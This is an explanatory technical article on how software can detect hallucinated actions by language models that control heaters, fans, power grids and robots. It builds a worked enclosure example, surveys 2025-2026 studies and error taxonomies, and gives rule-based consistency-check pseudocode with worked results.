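# Detecting hallucinated actions when a language model controls a physical system

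## How a language model controls equipment from sensor readings

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2023, researchers have tried to run physical equipment with LLMs. Software writes the latest measurements into a prompt, the model returns a command, and other software passes the command to a heater, fan or air-conditioning unit. An LLM used this way is called an LLM controller, whether it commands the equipment at every step or only sets targets.

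Sometimes the model's command, or the explanation that comes with it, contradicts the measurements in the prompt. Either case is a hallucinated action. A small program between the model and the equipment can catch some of these contradictions before anything switches on. It tests "semantic-numerical consistency", which means whether the words, numbers and measurements of one step agree. The term is descriptive and has no standard definition or benchmark.

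### One control step

The following example is invented, with round numbers so that the sums stay easy. A closed box, the enclosure, contains a thermometer, a heater and a fan. The thermometer reads 26.0 °C. The operator wants 22.0 °C, which makes 22.0 the setpoint, the value that a controller tries to hold. The air around the enclosure is at 18.0 °C. The heater and the fan are the actuators, the parts that act on the process. The heater level h can take any value from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and the fan f is either 0 or 1. If T is the temperature inside, then in one minute it changes by

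0.5h − 0.1(T − 18)f

degrees. Full heat adds half a degree a minute. The fan draws in outside air and removes a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, so it cools a hot enclosure quickly and does nothing at all at 18.0 °C. The formula ignores heat that leaks through the walls: with both devices off, the temperature stays where it is.

At the start of each control step, software reads the thermometer and writes the reading into the prompt, together with the setpoint, the outside temperature and the permitted values of h and f. These measurements, targets and limits are the sensor context. In this example, they are the only information the model has for choosing an action.

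The model then returns an action, the machine-readable command, and usually a rationale, the explanation in words. Designers generally ask for structured output, which means text in a fixed format such as JSON, where every value has a named field. A program can then find the command without having to interpret prose. A sound answer for the enclosure looks like this:

`{"rationale": "The enclosure is 4.0 °C above the setpoint and the outside air is cooler, so the heater stays off and the fan runs.", "h": 0, "f": 1}`

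A short program then extracts h and f from the text, or reports a failure if the text is malformed. The software sends the two values to the heater and the fan. The formula gives a temperature change of 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 × (26.0 − 18.0) × 1 = −0.8, so a minute later the thermometer reads 25.2 °C. That reading goes into the next prompt, and the step repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured effect of each command influences the next one. If the model keeps returning the same action, the enclosure cools more slowly as it gets closer to the outside temperature, and drops below 22.0 °C in the seventh minute.

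The software should check each action after parsing the model's output and before sending anything to the actuators, when it has the sensor context, the rationale and the command values. If the check rejects the action, the software switches to a fallback, such as a safe preset command or a conventional controller. Checking only format and range is not enough, because the command h = 1, f = 0 is valid JSON with both values in range, yet it would heat an enclosure that is already four degrees too warm.

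### Commands, targets and advice

In the enclosure, the model itself controls the heater and fan every minute. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes a very similar system, an acrylic greenhouse box of 50 by 50 by 60 cm with a live plant inside, a 100-watt heater and a fan. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the current, target and outside temperatures and returned a heater level between 0 and 1, an on or off command for the fan, and a rationale. Some versions could also query a database of earlier runs or test candidate commands on a predictive model. All versions followed the target temperature, but none was both the most accurate and the most sparing in its use of the actuators. The researchers left hard safety checks around the output to future work.

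A model can also set targets and leave the switching to a thermostat or another conventional controller. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated office floor with five zones. Every 15 minutes, the model received the state of the building, a description of how its zones and equipment connect, and the last ten steps of history. It returned a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone, in JSON. The software accepted heating setpoints from 12.0 to 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints from 23.25 to 30.0 °C, and required the heating setpoint to be lower than the cooling setpoint. For any other output, it used a rule-based fallback. This arrangement limits some errors, because a bad setpoint can only move a room towards a temperature inside the permitted range. It also makes errors harder to detect, because the effect of a setpoint depends on what the thermostat does with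 it. A check therefore has to take the thermostat into account.

When the model only advises an operator, the operator's control over the final decision is a limited safeguard. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that the model presents correct and incorrect numbers in the same format and with the same confidence, so an operator cannot judge either without redoing the calculation. For power grids, they propose that the model produce no numbers itself. The model interprets the request and picks a tool, a trusted solver program computes the physical quantities, and a verification step checks the result against physical and operating limits before the operator sees it. In their test on scheduling electric car charging, the model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as the version with the solver.

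Some systems combine a language model with another controller. In simulations of a seven-zone office building, a language model only shortlisted sensible commands, and a separate program trained by reinforcement learning chose among them. The predicted share of dissatisfied occupants was 53.1% lower than with the best controller that used only a language model.

### What researchers have tried in 2025 and 2026

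In the simplest case on record, a language model running on a desktop computer controlled the heater in a simulated oven. Researchers gave it plain-English rules for a relay with hysteresis, which switches the heater on below one temperature, switches it off above a higher one, and leaves it unchanged in between to keep it from switching on and off rapidly. The setpoint was 150 °C, with a tolerance of 10 °C. At each step, the model received the last temperature and its own previous command. It could return exactly one token, and only 0 or 1 was valid. After repeated invalid answers, a conventional software version of the relay supplied the command.

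In the validation run the model chose the same command as the coded relay at every step. Both switched the heater 20 times, and the model produced no invalid output. A 1,000-step simulation showed the same regular rise and fall of temperature without drift, and noise on the thermometer raised the number of switches only from 20 to 21. The instruction to keep the last command mattered a great deal: with a single threshold in its place, the model switched the heater 58 times. (The published account is not quite consistent, since it elsewhere speaks of agreement on "most steps".)

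This is good evidence that a language model can follow a two-threshold rule for a long time, but not of much more. Choosing the correct command only required comparing one number with two others, which ordinary code already did. The validator checked only whether the token was a 0 or a 1, so it would have accepted a 1 at 170 °C. A single token also leaves no room for a rationale that could be checked against the temperature reading.

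*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a real 322 m² office in Yokohama with seven air-conditioning units. The trial ran in two periods between 15 January and 8 March, apparently in 2024. When GPT-4 worked from text alone, energy use fell by 47.92% and discomfort by 26.36%. When a second model added descriptions of an overhead map showing people and temperatures, the energy saving was 34.97% and the gain in comfort was 25.93%. Bhatt and colleagues cite the text-only results, as 47.9% and 26.3%, but describe the trial as control with a multimodal model, meaning one that takes images as well as text.

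In the trial, GPT-4 chose setpoints every two hours between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., within a range such as 18 to 26 °C. The software queried it ten times for each prediction and kept the most frequent answer. People then double-checked the settings and entered them by hand, so the model's role was between setting targets and giving advice. The baseline was an automatic mode fixed at 23 °C. The text-only version still showed a significant saving in a regression that accounted for outdoor temperature and the number of people present. But the trial included no conventional controller that could lower the setpoint or switch units off when the room was warm enough. Both actions save electricity regardless of who or what chooses them, so the trial doesn't show how much of the saving required a language model.

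The model's control decisions depend heavily on the sensor context. The text-only version could switch off a unit with people sitting nearby, because its prompt indicated their presence only when they sent in comfort ratings.

In Bhatt and colleagues' simulated office floor, a current model gave malformed or out-of-range answers in 0.0744% of steps, or about one in 1,300, and the fallback took over. This figure excludes any setpoint that is in range but makes no sense for the room.

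*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning published by the end of March 2026. Four reached the level of a pilot in a real building, and none reported sustained operation. Only 15 of the studies dealt mainly with control. The reviewers rated no study as ready for use now, three as near-term and 63 as research only. They think language models should interpret documents and support staff, while conventional methods keep running the fast control loops. The review excluded preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so it would miss any installation not written up in a journal, and it did not cover factories or power grids.

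Governments have still started to prepare for wider use. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that run plants and utilities. The guidance covers AI in general, not only language models, and the risks it lists include process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes.

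### Why a wrong number is worse here than in a chat

An LLM controller that sets a heater wrongly changes the physical temperature, whereas a chatbot that states a temperature wrongly misinforms a reader, who may notice and ask again. Suppose the model in the enclosure returns h = 1, f = 0 at 26.0 °C. The temperature rises to 26.5 °C, when the sound action would have lowered it to 25.2 °C. The next prompt then contains 26.5, an accurate reading of a state caused by the model's error. Even if every later action is sound, the enclosure now needs nine minutes instead of seven to get below the setpoint. A system that changes slowly and tolerates small errors can handle that delay. But if the model repeats the error at every step, it will keep heating the enclosure even though each new reading is accurate.

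Errors of this sort occur even when no one plants them. Before their office trial, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C, with a cooling target of 22 °C. GPT-4 assigned more cooling to the room at 19 °C, which needed none, than to the room at 23 °C. It put the rooms in a consistent order in only about 30% of the trials.

In a plainer case, the greenhouse box was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31.0 °C. The prompt told GPT-4o to use an earlier experiment as a guide, but the query for the relevant data never ran. GPT-4o still returned a heater level of 0.75 with the fan on, drawing in air at 22.6 °C, and its rationale referred to "historical data" that it had not retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues call this a hallucination and propose that the software confirm the evidence exists before passing on any action.

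Another of the paper's examples is more instructive because it is presented as a success. The greenhouse was at 27 °C with a target of 30 °C, and GPT-4o tried four heater levels on a small neural network that predicts temperature. Full heat gave 30.08 °C and a level of 0.8 gave 28.93 °C. GPT-4o chose 0.8, described in the printed record as the level that came closest to 30 °C, although its predicted temperature missed the target by 1.07 degrees and that of full heat missed by only 0.08. Another reason given is that full heat could overshoot the target, but the predicted overshoot was only those 0.08 degrees. The published examples are condensed from longer logs, so the error may have been introduced during condensing. Either way, readers will miss it unless they compare the predicted temperatures with the target.

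The remaining difference is time. In Yokohama, people could look over the settings for seven units in five rounds a day. The enclosure needs a command every minute, or 1,440 a day, and nobody will read that many rationales. The software can't keep asking the model again either, because the requests would take too long. In the simulated office of Bhatt and colleagues, a request took 4.1 seconds on average, which hardly matters when the next decision is 15 minutes away. At the same speed, ten further requests made one after another would take 41 of the 60 seconds between the enclosure's commands, with the heater still running on the previous command. The software can compare two numbers already in memory in no noticeable time.

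## What counts as a hallucinated action

Researchers first used "hallucination" to describe content in a summary or translation that the source text did not support. Later authors extended the word to factual errors, a shift that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces. The word can now mean that an output contradicts either the context the model received or the facts about the world.

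A true output can still be a hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. Software can find such a contradiction from the model's input and output alone. It needs further information to detect an extrinsic hallucination, which the input can neither confirm nor contradict, according to *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025).

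Suppose the thermometer in the enclosure is stuck at 26.0 °C while the air is really at 22.0 °C. A rationale that gives the temperature as 26.0 °C is false but faithful to the sensor context, so software that has only the prompt and the answer will pass it. The same software will flag a rationale that gives 22.0 °C, because that figure contradicts the sensor context and is true only by accident. These are the right results for a check on the model, which had no access to the real temperature. The same principle appears in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), where factuality needs an outside authority but hallucination can mean a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

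A hallucinated action, then, is an action, or a claim made with it, that contradicts the sensor context or the physical consequence of the action by more than a stated tolerance. The test is a subtraction. Let v be the value that the model claims or commands, and v̂ the value that the data or a physical model imply. The difference v − v̂ is the residual, and the output counts as a hallucination when

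|v − v̂| > ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest residual that counts as ordinary error. If ε is 0.2 °C for temperatures in the enclosure, a claim of 26.1 °C passes because its residual is 0.1 °C, but a claim of 20.0 °C fails because its residual is −6.0 °C.

### A definition from power grids

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) develops such a definition for a simulated rural power feeder, the network of lines that supplies an area. Three learned programs run in sequence every 15 minutes. A forecaster predicts the load and available renewable power at each bus, or connection point, and an estimator estimates the voltages. A dispatcher then controls the batteries and sets the curtailment, which is how much wind and solar plants must reduce their output. Only the dispatcher is a language model. It has just 0.83 million parameters and was trained only for this task. Its rationale consists of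 two numbers, the highest voltage predicted after the action and the total power curtailed, with no explanation in prose.

Any value that one of these programs passes on without a statement of uncertainty is a claim. A claim is a hallucination if it differs from the physically realised value by more than the tolerance for that quantity. For voltages the tolerance is 0.01 per unit, where 1.00 is the nominal voltage. For power it is 10% of the device's rating, and for the charge of a battery 5 percentage points. An action is a hallucination in any of four cases:

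- It breaks a device limit by more than the tolerance. In the enclosure, h = 1.4 would do so.
- It leaves a voltage outside the permitted band by more than 0.002 per unit, although a reference controller finds a safe action in the same state.
- Its rationale contradicts the physical consequence of the action by more than the tolerance. An example is a prediction of 23.0 °C for an action that leads to 25.2 °C.
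- The software cannot parse it.

The second case applies only if a safe action existed, so a controller is not faulted when it had no safe option. Suppose the enclosure's prompt also sets an upper limit of 25.5 °C. At 26.0 °C, leaving both devices off counts as a hallucination because it breaks the limit, while turning on the fan would bring the temperature down to 25.2 °C within the minute. If the limit were 24.0 °C, no permitted action could meet it in one minute, and the model would not be at fault.

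Bahi and Masrur measure claims against the true state of the grid, which they know because they simulate it. An operator of real equipment has only sensor readings and perhaps a physical model, so checks there can only approximate this definition. The hallucination rate also depends on the choice of tolerance, so a rate reported without its tolerance means little. On the same test days, 0.46% of the load forecasts were hallucinations at the chosen tolerance, 3.3% at half that tolerance and 0.02% at double.

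The definition also separates root hallucinations, which start in the program that emits them, from propagated ones, which disappear when that program receives correct inputs from the others. In an enclosure with a single model, it is similarly useful to ask whether the error would disappear if the prompt were correct.

### Errors with other causes

If the thermometer sticks, or an attacker alters its readings before they reach the prompt, the sensor context is wrong, and a model that repeats it faithfully has not hallucinated in the sense used here. Bahi and Masrur define hallucination slightly differently. They distinguish an attack, which changes the measurements from outside, from a hallucination, which a learned program produces itself, from correct or already corrupted inputs. By their definition, a dispatcher that reasons soundly from a bad forecast can still produce a propagated hallucination.

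A definition that measures a model's claims against the world, within a tolerance, excludes ordinary forecast error only because that error is small. Suppose a factory starts up without notice and the load departs from the forecast by 15% of the rating. The definition makes that forecast a hallucination, although it contradicted nothing anyone knew at the time. A definition tied to the sensor context avoids this problem.

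Poor control is harder to separate from hallucination. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test for software agents that operate websites and other programs, hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions. Clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, because the agent has invented part of the page. Navigating to the wrong page may only show that the agent doesn't know the site. Other wrong actions come from flawed planning or from a context window too short to hold the earlier steps. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the cause of the error, which a program that compares numbers cannot determine. Zhang and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to relate the agent's apparent intention to its context.

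The equipment responds to a hallucinated command in the same way whatever caused it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in networked control, treats a hallucination as a bounded disturbance, comparable to a corrupted measurement that the controller accepts, so existing robust control methods can be applied. For the enclosure at 26.0 °C, the bound is 1.3 degrees in one minute, the difference between the effects of full heat and the fan alone. The bound limits the damage from a single step but cannot be used to distinguish a hallucinated command from a sound one.

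### Three hard cases

Suppose that at 26.0 °C the model leaves the heater and the fan off and explains that this protects the plant inside from a draught. This cautious choice leaves the enclosure four degrees too warm. It is poor control but not a hallucination, because nothing in the answer is false and the prompt gives no upper limit. The answer would be a hallucination if the rationale also claimed, falsely, that the temperature would fall to 25.2 °C. It would also be one if the prompt gave an upper limit of 25.5 °C, even with an accurate rationale, because the model would be ignoring a limit it could have met. This last condition is a safety criterion, but it belongs in the definition because limits are part of the sensor context.

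In another answer, the heater is off and the fan is on, as they should be, but the rationale gives the outside temperature as 12.0 °C when the prompt gives 18.0 °C. Zhang and colleagues' scheme doesn't obviously cover this case, since the action is correct. It counts as a hallucinated action here because a claim made with the action contradicts the sensor context. An operator who relies on the rationale would expect the fan to cool the enclosure by 1.4 degrees in the next minute, but it will cool it by only 0.8. The same misreading could also produce a wrong command on a day when the outside air is too warm for cooling.

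A tolerance is needed to allow for rounding slips. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chat models from October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations. Answers counted as correct only if they exactly matched the display of online calculators from a company that employs several of the researchers. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%. The researchers used a separate category, "hallucination", for invented data, constants or references.

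In one of the researchers' problems, the model must calculate the balance of a savings account, and the reference answer is $53,892.27. A model that answered $53,890.45 scored zero, although it was off by only 0.003%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, that answer would pass, and so would two others that the researchers classed as calculation errors. Control needs a similar tolerance, based on the smallest difference that affects the equipment. If the model predicts 25 °C where the formula gives 25.2 °C, the heater and the fan are unaffected. A small error can still matter near a switching point. A model that rounds 22.1 °C to 22 °C may leave the fan off, but the enclosure is then only 0.1 °C too warm, which is also within the tolerance.

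### The three comparisons

Each control step has a sensor context, a rationale and an action, so there are three pairs to compare. The following answers all respond to the same prompt, with 26.0 °C inside, 18.0 °C outside and a setpoint of 22.0 °C.

**Context against rationale.** The model writes, "The enclosure is at 20.0 °C, below the setpoint, so the heater runs", and returns h = 1, f = 0. The command follows from the rationale, but the temperature in the rationale is six degrees off the actual reading. Software can detect this error from the prompt and the rationale alone. This category also includes the greenhouse rationale that cited "historical data" nobody had retrieved.

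A model's action can contradict its stated rationale. Suppose the model writes, "The enclosure is too warm, so turn the heater off and run the fan", but returns h = 0.8, f = 1. The rationale fits the readings, but the command leaves the heater on. The formula gives a change of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 8.0 = −0.4, so the enclosure still cools, but at half the proper rate because the heater works against the fan. A program that checked only whether the temperature moves in the right direction would accept the command.

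Software can compare an action with the context the model was given. Suppose the model writes, "The enclosure is 4.0 °C above the setpoint, so the heater runs at full power", and returns h = 1, f = 0. It has quoted the readings correctly, and the command matches the rationale, but the inference from the readings to the command is wrong. To detect this error, the software must know something about the equipment, at least that a heater raises the temperature. When a model returns no rationale, as in the simulated oven, this is the only comparison available.

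Comparing context with action would also have caught the misquoted 20.0 °C, since that answer heats an enclosure that is already warm. It would not have caught the false outside temperature of 12.0 °C, because the action there was right. Even when two comparisons flag the same answer, using both helps an engineer find the fault. A misquoted reading suggests that the model mixed up its inputs, while a correct reading followed by the wrong command suggests a fault in its reasoning.

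Bahi and Masrur's four cases fit into the same scheme. Breaking a device limit and choosing an unsafe action are conflicts between context and action. The third case compares rationale with action, and the software must use a physical model to calculate what the action will do before it can check the rationale's prediction. In the fourth case, the software cannot parse the answer, so it has nothing to compare.

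### GridAnchor's eight types

For training and testing, Bahi and Masrur divide hallucinations into eight types, H1 to H8. The first six alter individual values, H7 adds a slow ramp, and H8 makes the dispatcher's rationale disagree with its action. Seven of them look like this in the enclosure, with the readings as before unless the table gives others:

| Type | What goes wrong | Instance |
|---|---|---|
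| H1, invented value | A typical value, drawn at random from the training data, replaces the right one | The rationale gives the inside temperature as 23.4 °C |
| H2, unit or scale slip | The value is in the wrong unit or off by a factor | The rationale gives 64.4 °C outside, which is 18.0 °C in Fahrenheit |
| H3, sign inversion | A plus becomes a minus | "4.0 °C below the setpoint" |
| H4, stale value | The value comes from an earlier step | The fan has run for four minutes and the reading is 23.2 °C, but the rationale still gives 26.0 °C |
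| H5, swapped entities | Two values change places | 18.0 °C inside and 26.0 °C outside |
| H7, slow drift | The error grows from step to step | Over four steps, the stated temperature is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 °C |
| H8, unfaithful rationale | The stated result does not follow from the action | The model runs the fan with the heater off and predicts 23.0 °C, where the formula gives 25.2 °C |

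H6 likewise alters individual values, at up to 20 buses or in up to three zones of the feeder at once.

Some types are easier to spot than others. An outside temperature of 64.4 °C is obviously wrong. An invented 23.4 °C is normal for the enclosure, so the error is visible only by comparison with the prompt. Swapped values both occur in the prompt, so a program that only checks whether each number appears there will pass the answer. A stale value was correct a few minutes earlier. In the feeder, Bahi and Masrur replay messages from an hour or a day before, and a complete old message is internally consistent.

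Slow drift is hard to classify under this definition. With a tolerance of 0.2 °C, the first two errors in the table are ordinary and the last two are hallucinations, although all four belong to one ramp. The same thing happened in the feeder, where even the strongest ramps pushed only 26.9% of the altered messages beyond the tolerance, so most of them were not hallucinations by Bahi and Masrur's definition.

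The list describes errors that researchers plant in a test, but models have also made some of these types of error on their own. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model that was supposed to drain a water tank sometimes proposed commands with a positive sign, which would have filled the tank faster. This is an H3 error in the action itself. In *GridAnchor*, the most frequent error the dispatcher made on its own was stating a total curtailment that its action did not produce, which resembles H8.

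### Other taxonomies

Research on agents that don't control physical systems mostly classifies hallucinations by what they contradict. Zhang and colleagues use three groups: actions unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of earlier steps, or to the agent's current observations. In one of their cases, an agent has to send passwords to two coworkers. Its click on the second coworker's name fails, so the page still shows the chat with the first. The agent acts as though the page had changed and sends the second coworker's information to the first. Its context contained everything it needed to notice the mistake, as with a heater command that is inconsistent with the reading in the prompt. The second group would apply to the enclosure once the prompt included past commands. For example, the model's rationale could include a false claim that the fan had been running when the record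 showed it was off.

These groups compare an action with its context. *HalluClear* (2026), which studies agents that operate a graphical screen, also includes contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its final action as one of its eight subtypes.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition. It covers "fictitious or erroneous operations", including plans that omit a step or put steps in the wrong order. The survey sorts these by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication. This helps trace a failure to its source, but it doesn't give a test that software could run on one answer. "Erroneous" covers almost any mistake, and overconfidence, which the definition names as the driving force, isn't visible in a command such as h = 1.

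*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tests models that plan for simulated household robots. Each model receives a task and a list of the objects in the room, with the states each object can take. The paper counts any mention of an object or state that is not on the list as a hallucination. The researchers tested 12 models on 2,574 prompts in which the task and room did not match. In one set of prompts, they removed every object the task required. On that set, in one of the two simulators, 37.6% of the objects Llama-3.3-70B mentioned were not in the room, compared with 1.5% on the original prompts.

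Such a rule is easy to program, but it requires exact wording. If the list contains "washer" and the model writes "washing machine", that counts as a hallucination. A check on an LLM controller's rationale has the same problem when the model calls the fan a ventilator. The rule also misses errors that involve only real objects. When models were told to switch on a washing machine that was not there, they turned on the shower instead. The shower was on the list, so the answer passed, but the action was wrong and unsafe. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a plan without hallucinations is not necessarily correct.

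For robots that generate movements directly, the definition does not depend on the context. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Visual-Language-Action Models*, call an action a hallucination if physics or the surroundings rule it out, for example because the arm would pass through a solid object. A plan hallucination is broader and includes valid movements that fail to reach the goal. They consider only tasks that have a solution, much as Bahi and Masrur require that a safe action existed. By this definition, heating the enclosure at 26.0 °C is not an action hallucination, because the heater can do it. It could be part of a plan hallucination if the temperature never reached the setpoint.

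Soh and Lim also prove that some of these errors can occur even when the model reads its input correctly. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Its model turns random noise into movements, and a small change in the noise produces a small change in the movement. If some noise sends the robot left and other noise sends it right, then some noise in between must send it into the obstacle. The model can avoid this by always choosing the same side, but then its movements are less varied. The proof depends on movements that vary smoothly with the noise, so it does not apply directly to an LLM controller, which writes its command as separate tokens. It does show that "hallucinated action" refers to quite different faults in robotics and in heater control.

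### Numbers without a source

The examples so far mostly involve a model getting a value from its prompt wrong, but a model can also supply a number it never received. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a power grid can take a new load or generator. Its language model is supposed to get figures for the grid from a simulator. When a user asked for the largest load that bus 14 of a standard test grid could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without running the simulation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW.

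Shamseldein reports related failures from the system's development. When asked follow-up questions, the agent invented details of limit violations instead of looking up the stored results. It also presented simulations from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", much like the greenhouse rationale.

None of the three comparisons would catch the 127 MW from the prompt alone. The prompt contained no capacity for bus 14, so it could neither support nor refute the claim, which *HalluLens* (2025) treats as a mark of extrinsic hallucination. The simulator supplies the missing v̂ of 3.9 MW, and the residual of about 123 MW is far beyond any reasonable tolerance. Sometimes no such value exists. If a rationale for the enclosure mentions a humidity of 45% but there is no humidity sensor, software can only report that the number has no source. The claim is unsupported but not contradicted,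 and a designer has to decide whether that is enough to reject the action.

It is unknown how often models invent numbers in this way. Shamseldein later asked DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 eight capacity questions each, with two of the system's safeguards switched off. Both models called the simulator every time, and a scan found no invented figures. But eight questions per model are too few to rule out a rare fault, and the scan recognised only fixed patterns such as a number followed by "MW". The 127 MW figure is therefore evidence only that a model can bypass its simulator. Pooling other studies would not supply a rate either because, according to *LAAF* (2026), hallucination studies differ too much in their definitions, prompts and subjects to give a defensible overall frequency.

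## Comparing the words with the numbers by explicit rules

The simplest semantic-numerical consistency check is a short program that an engineer writes by hand. It subtracts the numbers in the sensor log from the numbers in the model's answer and compares the differences with fixed tolerances.

Similar checks exist for controllers that don't use a language model. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) adds a "semantic check" to the controller of a car's antilock brakes to detect when attackers tamper with its commands. "Semantic" here refers to what the brakes are supposed to do, not to text. The check uses a mathematical model of normal braking to calculate bounds for the controller's output. It runs in an isolated part of the processor and receives the sensor signals before the controller does, so a compromised controller cannot feed it false inputs. A check on an LLM controller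 should be equally independent and take its readings from the sensor log, never from the model's answer.

### What the answer has to contain

The enclosure's answers so far have had a rationale in prose and two command values. To check the rationale by subtraction, the designer has to ask for its contents in labelled fields as well: the readings the model used, the direction in which it wants the temperature to move, each device with its unit and command, and the expected effect. The sound answer then looks like this:

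`{"readings": {"inside": [26.0, "C"], "outside": [18.0, "C"]}, "direction": "fall", "commands": {"heater": [0, "level"], "fan": [1, "on/off"]}, "expected_change": [-0.8, "C"], "rationale": "The enclosure is too warm and the outside air is cooler, so the heater stays off and the fan runs."}`

Bahi and Masrur go further by limiting the dispatcher on their simulated feeder to a vocabulary of 31 symbols. For each zone, it must write a sign and four digits for battery power, then two digits for curtailment. It must end with four digits for the highest expected voltage and five for the total curtailment. Any other sequence counts as a hallucination. A general-purpose model has to produce more varied text, but it can still fill in fixed fields next to its prose.

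The fields should include units so that software, rather than the model, does the conversion. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examined how models decide which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Differences between the numbers and between the sizes of the units explained the models' choices better than the converted quantities did. The study covered only single comparisons and no reasoning models, but converting units in code is exact and takes negligible computation.

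The code must convert temperature readings and temperature changes differently. A reading of 64.4 °F converts to (64.4 − 32) × 5/9 = 18.0 °C. A change is converted without subtracting 32, so −1.44 °F becomes −1.44 × 5/9 = −0.8 °C. A program that applied the formula for readings to this change would get −18.6 °C and wrongly flag a correct answer.

### The algorithm

The following pseudocode checks one answer for the enclosure. T is the logged inside temperature, T_out is the logged outside temperature, and h_last is the last heater level sent. The example is invented, including the limit on how fast the heater level may rise.

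```
if a field is missing or unreadable:           flag "format" and stop
convert temperatures to °C and h to a level from 0 to 1

for each quoted reading:
    if |quoted - logged| > 0.2:                flag "reading"
if h < 0 or h > 1 or f is neither 0 nor 1:     flag "range"
if h - h_last > 0.6:                           flag "rate"

d = 0.5*h - 0.1*(T - T_out)*f                  # modelled change in a minute

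if the sign of d is not the stated direction:  flag "direction"
if |T - setpoint| > 0.2 and d moves T away:    flag "setpoint"
if |stated change - d| > 0.2:                  flag "effect"

if there are no flags:                         send h and f
```

The program treats a change of less than 0.05 °C as "hold" rather than as a rise or a fall. The rate rule limits only increases, because it should never delay switching the heater off. The setpoint rule flags commands that move the temperature the wrong way but allows the model to do nothing. The model that left both devices off to protect the plant from a draught would therefore pass, provided it stated "hold" and a change of zero.

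The formula for d has to use the logged temperatures. Suppose the model misquotes the outside temperature as 12.0 °C and predicts a fall of 1.4 °C. If the formula used the misquoted value, it would also give −1.4, and the prediction would pass the effect rule.

### The rules applied to the enclosure

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the sound answer and to five contradictory ones. In every case, it is 26.0 °C inside and 18.0 °C outside, the setpoint is 22.0 °C, and the last heater level was 0.5. No command breaks the range or rate limit.

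| Answer | Quoted minus logged reading (°C) | Command | Modelled change d (°C) | Stated change minus d (°C) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0 | h = 0, f = 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 | None |
| "The enclosure is at 20.0 °C, so the heater runs" | 20.0 − 26.0 = −6.0 | h = 1, f = 0 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Reading, setpoint |
| "Turn the heater off so that it cools" | 0 | h = 0.8, f = 0 | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 | −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 | Direction, setpoint, effect |
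| "Turn the heater off and run the fan" | 0 | h = 0.8, f = 1 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 | Effect |
| "4.0 °C above the setpoint, so full heat" | 0 | h = 1, f = 0 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Setpoint |
| "The outside air is at 12.0 °C, so run the fan" | 12.0 − 18.0 = −6.0 | h = 0, f = 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −1.4 + 0.8 = −0.6 | Reading, effect |

In the third row, the rationale includes a predicted fall of 0.5 °C, but the command leaves the heater at 0.8 with the fan off. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 8.0 × 0 = +0.4, so the temperature would rise to 26.4 °C. The prediction would be wrong even if the model had really switched the heater off, because the formula has no heat loss through the walls and the temperature would have stayed at 26.0 °C. The effect rule would still have flagged the predicted fall in that case.

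The answer that misquotes the inside temperature as 20.0 °C passes the direction and effect rules because it is internally consistent. The answer with the heater and fan both running passes every rule except the last. If the designer had required a direction but not an expected change, the software would have sent the command.

### What each rule needs in advance

The rules differ in how much an engineer must know about the equipment before the first step.

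| Rule | Needed in advance | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Names and types of the fields | Unreadable or incomplete answers |
| Reading | Sensor log, units and a tolerance for each sensor | Invented, swapped or stale values, unit slips, wrong signs in quoted readings |
| Range and rate | Device limits and the last command | Impossible levels, sudden jumps, some unit slips such as h = 80 for 80% |
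| Direction | Which way each device moves the temperature | Commands that do the opposite of the stated intention |
| Setpoint | The target and a tolerance around it | Correct readings followed by a command in the wrong direction |
| Effect | A model of the equipment that predicts amounts | Unfaithful rationales, a right direction with a wrong size |

With labels, the reading rule can catch swapped temperatures, because the labelled differences are −8.0 and +8.0 °C. It still misses slow drift until the drift exceeds the tolerance.

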